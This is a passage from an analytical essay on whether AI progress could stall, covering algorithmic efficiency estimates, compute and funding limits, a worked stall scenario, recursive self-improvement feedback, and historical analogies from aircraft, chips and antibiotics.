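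### Exhausted ideas

Soil screening stopped yielding new antibiotics after researchers found the common ones, and speech recognition stalled until researchers replaced one of its main components. AI could stall in the same way if developers have already found the easy improvements to their algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a statistical model to hundreds of language models to estimate how fast algorithms have improved. It estimates that a given level of performance needed about 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012.

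Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced that gain. They trained small language models, removed one modern feature at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most features saved less than half the compute. Even with estimates from other research added, the total gain was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that some inventions help more at larger scale. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the size of models in 2023 gives the following gains:

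| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,400 times |

For a very small model, the same inventions might give only about a 20-fold gain. Most of the measured progress in algorithms therefore came from applying two ideas at ever larger scale. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

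This can also mislead anyone who measures algorithmic progress. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token and roughly doubles efficiency at any size. A series of ever larger models with this design shows no progress over ordinary transformers after that first doubling. The same series appears to improve by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, even though nobody has invented anything new.

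The experiments are direct evidence, but their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. The newer study's result also conflicts with the 2024 study, which found that inventions had hardly changed how steeply error falls with compute. The newer study stops in 2023, but it cites an estimate that reasoning models later brought a gain equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute, so researchers still had new ideas after 2023.

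*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past inventions favoured large models but offers another possible reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work at a fixed size instead. Nobody has tested this, because compute is still growing.

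Whitfill and colleagues turn the dependence on compute into a forecast. They assume that research on algorithms follows this rule:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the best algorithms, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much running more experiments helps. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times E's growth rate. The time horizon depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if all compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast.

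They applied this rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. This projection assumes that compute for experiments limits research more than the supply of researchers does, so it would be wrong if AI systems could take over much of the research and make up for the missing compute.

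### Deliberate limits

A government or company could also slow AI on purpose, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land slowed the development of supersonic aircraft. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons present trends might break.

AI companies paused some of their own training for safety in 2026, but the pauses did not produce a plateau. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year in the third quarter, and the Epoch index reached a new record in November. A pause by itself delays progress by roughly its own length. At the recent rate of one doubling every 129 days, a month without any progress would leave the time horizon about 15% below its trend, and a year would leave it about 86% below. The companies' suppliers keep building during a pause, so developers may have more chips when they resume.

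A longer halt would have to cover every leading developer, because the best result would keep rising if even one of them continued. Each company that pauses also gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

Limits on data centres work more slowly, because they restrict new capacity and leave existing chips running. Hobbs and colleagues mention a project in Chile that stopped temporarily over its water use, and note that some new designs need no fresh water. In Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit Amazon to 300 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre, less than a third of what it wanted. Such disputes can delay a site, but companies can often build elsewhere. Despite local opposition, total investment had reached a record by October 2026.

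Limits on chips have wider effects. American export rules forbid companies to sell the most advanced AI chips directly to Chinese firms, though LaC News24 reports that those firms can still use such chips remotely. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a strict limit on compute would also slow the improvement of algorithms. It would make good ideas harder to recognise too, because some show their full value only in large models.

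Deliberate limits could cause a plateau lasting years only if several governments agreed on them and enforced them. Governments were not doing this at the end of 2026, but a serious accident could change that faster than the electricity supply could change.

### A worked stall scenario

The following scenario combines a shortage of money with strong demand from customers. The dates and the response of investors are assumptions, not forecasts.

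| Part of the scenario | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Cause | Investors stop funding losses, and developers give all new compute to paying customers |
| Onset | Budgets freeze at the start of 2028, and the plateau becomes visible in 2029 |
| Affected measure | Time horizon of the best AI system |
| Duration | Three years of frozen research compute, including about two years of near-plateau |
| Restart condition | Developers earn enough to increase research compute again |

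At the start of 2028, data-centre companies have been short of cash for more than a year, and lenders refuse to finance further growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals have to keep their compute budgets flat. Cheaper hardware still gives them 30% more compute each year, but customer demand grows faster than that, and serving customers brings in money immediately.

Training, experiments and serving users have recently each taken about a third of the power used for AI, according to Epoch AI. The scenario therefore starts with two-thirds of compute going to training and experiments. That amount of compute then stays fixed while total compute grows.

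Two more assumptions turn this into a time horizon. First, algorithmic efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year before the freeze, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. After the freeze, with compute for experiments fixed, it grows by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage (β = 1 in the formula above). Second, the time horizon rises with the square root of the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. This roughly fits the record from 2019 to 2025, when compute and the time horizon both grew about 3.3-fold a year.

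| Start of year | Total compute | Share for research and training | Algorithmic efficiency | Time horizon | Time horizon on the 2019–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.0 | 67% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2029 | 1.3 | 51% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2030 | 1.7 | 39% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 2031 | 2.2 | 30% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 35 |

Progress takes a year to fade because researchers are still improving their algorithms. From 2029 to 2031 the time horizon rises by only about 45% in total, whereas on the old trend it would have grown nearly elevenfold. This is a severe slowdown rather than a plateau, but the two would be hard to tell apart with measurements as uncertain as METR's were in 2026.

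The compute that serves customers would still grow about 4.6-fold in three years, so AI use could boom while the best systems hardly improved.

The weakest assumption is that every leading developer freezes its research. Google can pay for AI from its advertising income, and if even one company kept expanding, the best AI systems would continue to improve. A financial crash could also leave data centres without tenants, and lower rents would let developers use more compute on the same budget. Either would shorten or prevent the stall.

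The stall ends when revenue covers the cost of serving customers and leaves enough for larger experiments. If developers then again devoted two-thirds of their compute to research and training, they would immediately have 2.2 times as much compute for that work, and the time horizon could rise by about half once they had trained new models. An outside observer could see the restart coming some months before any test score rose, because the developers' accounts would show a growing share of spending on research.

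## Where the analogies fail

AI differs from aircraft, reactors and antibiotics in several ways that could make a plateau less likely or shorter, though most of these are differences of degree. Forecasters' choice of past cases can also mislead them, however closely AI resembles those cases.

### Many measures, shared inputs

The analogy with airliners fails because AI has no single measure as central as cruising speed. Drag limited that speed, and airlines could not make up for the limit with other improvements. AI developers whose models stop improving at one kind of task can work on another. They can also get the same result in different ways, such as by using more training compute, better algorithms or better data.

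Forecasters often assume that compute and algorithms can fully replace each other:

effective compute = A × T

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling training compute, so better algorithms could keep AI improving even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The reply is that the inputs may share a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, considers an extreme alternative:

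capability = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Reality probably lies between the two formulas, because some inventions save compute in models of any size and others help mainly in large ones.

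Finding better algorithms takes compute too. The same paper cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Two of its authors had earlier tried to measure how far extra researchers could make up for a lack of compute, but their results were inconclusive.

Having several inputs protects developers well against a shortage of an input such as text, much less against a shortage of compute, and hardly at all against a shortage of money, which pays for everything else.

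### AI that helps to build AI

Unlike aircraft, AI systems can do some of the work of the researchers who improve them, and they might take over more of it than earlier technologies did. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* goes further, arguing that earlier technologies relied on human engineers for every upgrade, while AI can speed up its own development. This overstates the difference, because engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and heat still stopped clock speeds from rising in 2004.

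Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed inside one company. Staff at first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. The table collects figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first figure comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, the last from a chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog, and the others from the paper by Cunningham et al.

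| Company | Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | under 5% | 80% |
| Anthropic | How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April) |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain from Claude | – | 4-fold |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding agents | – | grew 100-fold in six months |
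| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on coding agents | near $0 (February) | about $600 (late August) |

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. A company can write far more code without making more discoveries, and spending on agents measures only their cost. The figures also all come from companies that benefit if people believe their systems are powerful.

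#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI could keep accelerating if developers added no more people or chips. Suppose the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The better model adds to research effort, the research improves algorithms, and the better algorithms raise the index again. The acceleration sustains itself if one point leads to more than one further point:

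r × u × c > 1

Here u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point. The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The last factor, c, is the number of index points gained each time algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold.

The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. It estimates c at about 6.5. The feedback then sustains itself only if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

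The paper estimates the actual value of u by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and even that falls short of 15% per point, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

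Feedback below the threshold still amplifies gains from outside. At 9%, each point gained from outside leads to a little more than half a point, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. If those rates stayed constant, the total would eventually exceed two points. But if people and chips stopped increasing, progress would keep slowing.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which outsiders can only estimate. The paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year. The table applies the paper's formula to the three highest estimates, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

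| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a real fourfold gain in productivity would already be enough. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, works out to about 4% per point and would fall short of all three thresholds. OpenAI's sudden increase in AI labour could mean that the threshold is higher than 15%, because if research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less than the paper assumes.

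The finding that feedback is too weak is therefore plausible but fragile. It also describes the past two years, and the paper predicts that each new point will add more to research than the last. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by two of the same authors, states that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

#### Why an acceleration could fizzle out

AI may help with only part of the research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI keeps making one of them cheaper. The total cost can never fall by more than half, because the other process still costs as much as before. Extra cores are limited in the same way, since they can't speed up the part of a program that can't run in parallel. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow to the rate at which the other process improves.

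AI may also take the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. Its early harvest is then a poor guide to how many apples it will pick later.

METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took them roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such improvements. The models made only small contributions. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the test shows how agents perform after the easy improvements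 have been made.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he holds the "reluctant view" that AI research will be automated from end to end. He estimates a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would not guarantee a lasting acceleration, because even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

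AI's contribution to research is a good reason to give the aircraft and nuclear cases less weight when forecasting a stall, but it does not yet justify expecting progress to continue if compute stops growing.

### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

A developer can copy a finished AI model any number of times, but an airline that wants a faster fleet has to buy every aircraft. CFG also points out that people can use AI on computers and phones they already own, whereas electricity required new wiring in every building. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

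Copying mainly makes an adoption stall less likely, because it spreads capabilities that already exist. If progress stalled and one developer then found a better method, copying would also help that method spread quickly. But copying does not produce the next capability, so it is weak evidence against a performance plateau.

Each copy also needs computers to run on. Training and using AI both require chip factories, data centres and power stations, and AI being software doesn't make these any faster to build. Citing The Economist, Cunningham and his co-authors report that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is only about an eighth of what the four biggest builders planned to invest worldwide in 2026 alone, so opposition had not come close to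 causing a general halt.

### Paying customers did not prevent earlier busts

Most AI research before the winters depended on government funding, while today's developers have private investors and tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The expert systems in Senator's comparison are a partial exception, since companies also paid for them.

Railways and telecommunications are better tests because both had private money and paying customers. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines. When they tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, which set off the panic of 1873. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in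 2002.

Customers kept using both railways and fibre. The American railway network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to about 93,000 in 1880, and much of the spare fibre later carried internet traffic. Investors lost money despite the revenue because they had paid for much more capacity than customers would buy at a profitable price.

EconoFact describes another way for a boom to end, in which the technology works but the companies that build it cannot keep enough of the gains. Falling AI prices make this a real possibility. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), an OECD paper, the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A company must now sell nearly five times as much at the same quality to earn the same revenue, unless customers pay more for better models. So far they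 have, since revenue rose steeply over the same period.

According to the paper on self-improvement, AI laboratories still get most of the money they spend from outside investors rather than from revenue. If those investors lost confidence, growing sales might not be enough to keep research budgets rising.

The railway and fibre busts also differ from a possible AI bust in two ways that affect capability. Engineers could keep improving locomotives when nobody was laying new track, but AI developers need more compute to make better models, so a fall in investment would affect performance much more directly. Track and fibre also stayed useful for decades, while chips quickly become outdated. If a fixed budget buys 30% more computing power each year, a five-year-old chip provides only about a quarter as much computing power per dollar of its original price as a new one. Data centre buildings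 and power connections would keep their value longer.

The busts are therefore good evidence that private funding can collapse even when a technology is useful, but they are little help in estimating how long AI progress would then stall.

### How forecasters choose their cases

People who look for plateaus tend to study technologies that stopped improving. These cases can show what stalled technologies have in common, but not how often technologies with the same features stall.

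Rising research costs do not reliably signal a coming plateau. They preceded the drought in new antibiotics, but they also accompanied four decades of steady growth in transistor counts. A forecaster who studied only antibiotics would greatly overestimate how strongly rising costs predict a plateau.

The OECD's scenarios have a related problem. Hobbs and colleagues started with four possible paths for AI, then matched each with a technology that had followed a similar path. With so many technologies to choose from, they could have found a match for almost any path. Even within computer chips, they could have used clock speed to match a stall and transistor counts to match steady progress. A good match therefore does not make a scenario more likely, though the OECD never claimed it did.

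Whether a field has stalled can depend on the measure used. Aircraft speeds stalled, but fuel burn kept falling. In fusion, the tokamak record stalled while the energy gain from laser experiments kept rising.

Forecasters also have to assume what curve progress will follow. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's long-term future depend less on technical facts than on whether people expect growth to be exponential, to follow an S-curve or to stagnate. Both optimists and sceptics have made wrong forecasts by assuming a curve. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extended the pattern of doubling in coal production to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the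 population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Modis said his forecast was only illustrative. Still, even though the forecast concerned a percentage, which cannot exceed 100, its fitted ceiling was well below the real level. Nobody knows the maximum for AI capability, or whether there is one.

Fisher and Severini's warning applies much better to forecasts that run for decades than to forecasts for the next few years. Scaling laws, chip supply and the effect of AI on research are all measurable, and each provides evidence about which shape is more likely in the near term. Their argument goes too far if it is taken to mean that evidence cannot settle anything.

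### Computing instead of transport

The reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, can change the outlook for AI considerably.

| | Transport | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that stalled | Airliner speed, 66 years so far | Clock speed, 22 years so far |
| What kept improving | Fuel burn, by about 1% a year | Transistors per chip, by about 35% a year |
| What users got instead | Cheaper flights to run, but no shorter | More calculations per second, for work that many cores can share |
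| What this suggests for AI | Capability could stay flat for a lifetime while AI gets cheaper | One measure could stall while another delivers most of the same benefit |

The choice of technologies to compare with AI can greatly affect an estimate of how long a plateau would last. In the data series collected by AI Impacts, six of the plateaus concern locomotives, land speed and the highest altitude people have reached, and they lasted 24 years on average. The only series on information technology, the capacity of optical fibre, has one plateau of five years. Switching from transport to information technology would cut the expected length of a plateau by almost four-fifths, but on the evidence of a single case from the 1980s.

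Computing is the more natural class for AI performance. AI runs on computers, developers can change software faster than aircraft makers can change aircraft, and users care about results more than about any one technical quantity. But the class is less reassuring than Moore's law alone, because it also includes speech recognition, which stalled for years, and expert systems, which never recovered. Moore's law is also not an independent precedent, since better chips have helped AI improve.

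Neither class of analogy covers all of AI. Speech recognition is a closer match than any vehicle when the question is whether a method has reached its limit. The history of power stations is more useful than the history of software for judging whether developers can get enough electricity.

### A normal technology?

Two broader views disagree about whether past technologies are a useful guide at all.

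CFG writes that AI's features "limit the utility of historical analogies", citing the rapid growth of capabilities, AI's role in its own research, and uncertainty about governments and international rivalry. It built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These conditions can combine in 512 ways. CFG's staff discarded combinations they considered implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

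This method avoids choosing a past case to fit a preferred outcome. But it replaces historical evidence with the judgement of staff and outside experts, who have their own assumptions about how technologies develop. CFG also uses history to argue for rapid change. It compares the fall in AI prices with the fall in solar panel prices, and it expects new methods to take over when old ones stop producing gains, as in earlier series of S-curves. Its three reasons justify being cautious about analogies but not ignoring them.

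By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A normal technology in their sense can still transform the economy, as electricity did. But they expect AI to change society slowly, because people and institutions take time to adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

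In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the development of products that use it and the spread of those products among users. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham et al., nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The rapid growth in AI revenue is evidence against this view, though companies can buy a tool long before they learn to use it well.

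Critics think the comparison with older technologies misses what is different about AI. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay it criticizes, *AI as Normal Technology*, is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not make the essay's claims wrong. A better objection is that AI plays a growing role in AI research, whereas electricity and the internet did not do research.

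Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology does not imply that its capabilities will soon stop improving. Electricity and the internet improved for decades, and slow adoption is compatible with fast progress in the lab. If they are right, past stalls in adoption become more relevant to AI's effects on society, and a performance plateau matters less in the short run because people would still be adopting existing systems.

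Both views could also be partly right. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI might accelerate at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while it improves slowly at management or design. Past technologies would then look like a poor guide inside an AI laboratory, though they might be a good one in most other workplaces.

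### Causes transfer better than durations

A past plateau can reveal a cause that forecasters can look for in AI. They can check whether each gain needs more compute than the last, whether investors are still willing to lend, and whether developers depend on a single method. These checks work even if AI resembles aircraft or drugs in no other way.

The length of a plateau depends on much more than its cause. The same kind of problem has lasted for very different periods, even within one field:

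| Cause | Shorter case | Longer case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips getting too hot | Early 1980s: no long stall, because CMOS was ready | Since 2004: 22 years so far |
| Funders losing confidence in AI | US government funding for AI: less than ten years | US funding for machine translation: about twenty years |
| A method running out | Speech recognition: 7 to 10 years | New antibiotic classes: about 45 to 60 years so far |

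In each pair, knowing the cause would not have told anyone how long to wait.

A forecaster can do better by using past cases to identify what might cause a stall and evidence about AI to estimate how long it would last. If AI stalled for lack of electricity, the relevant figure would be the three to five years that Epoch AI thinks developers would need to expand the supply, not the 36 years without new American reactors. If investors withdrew, the length of the stall would depend on how soon revenue could pay for larger experiments. If the current method were exhausted, there would be no comparable figure, because nobody knows when researchers will find a better one.
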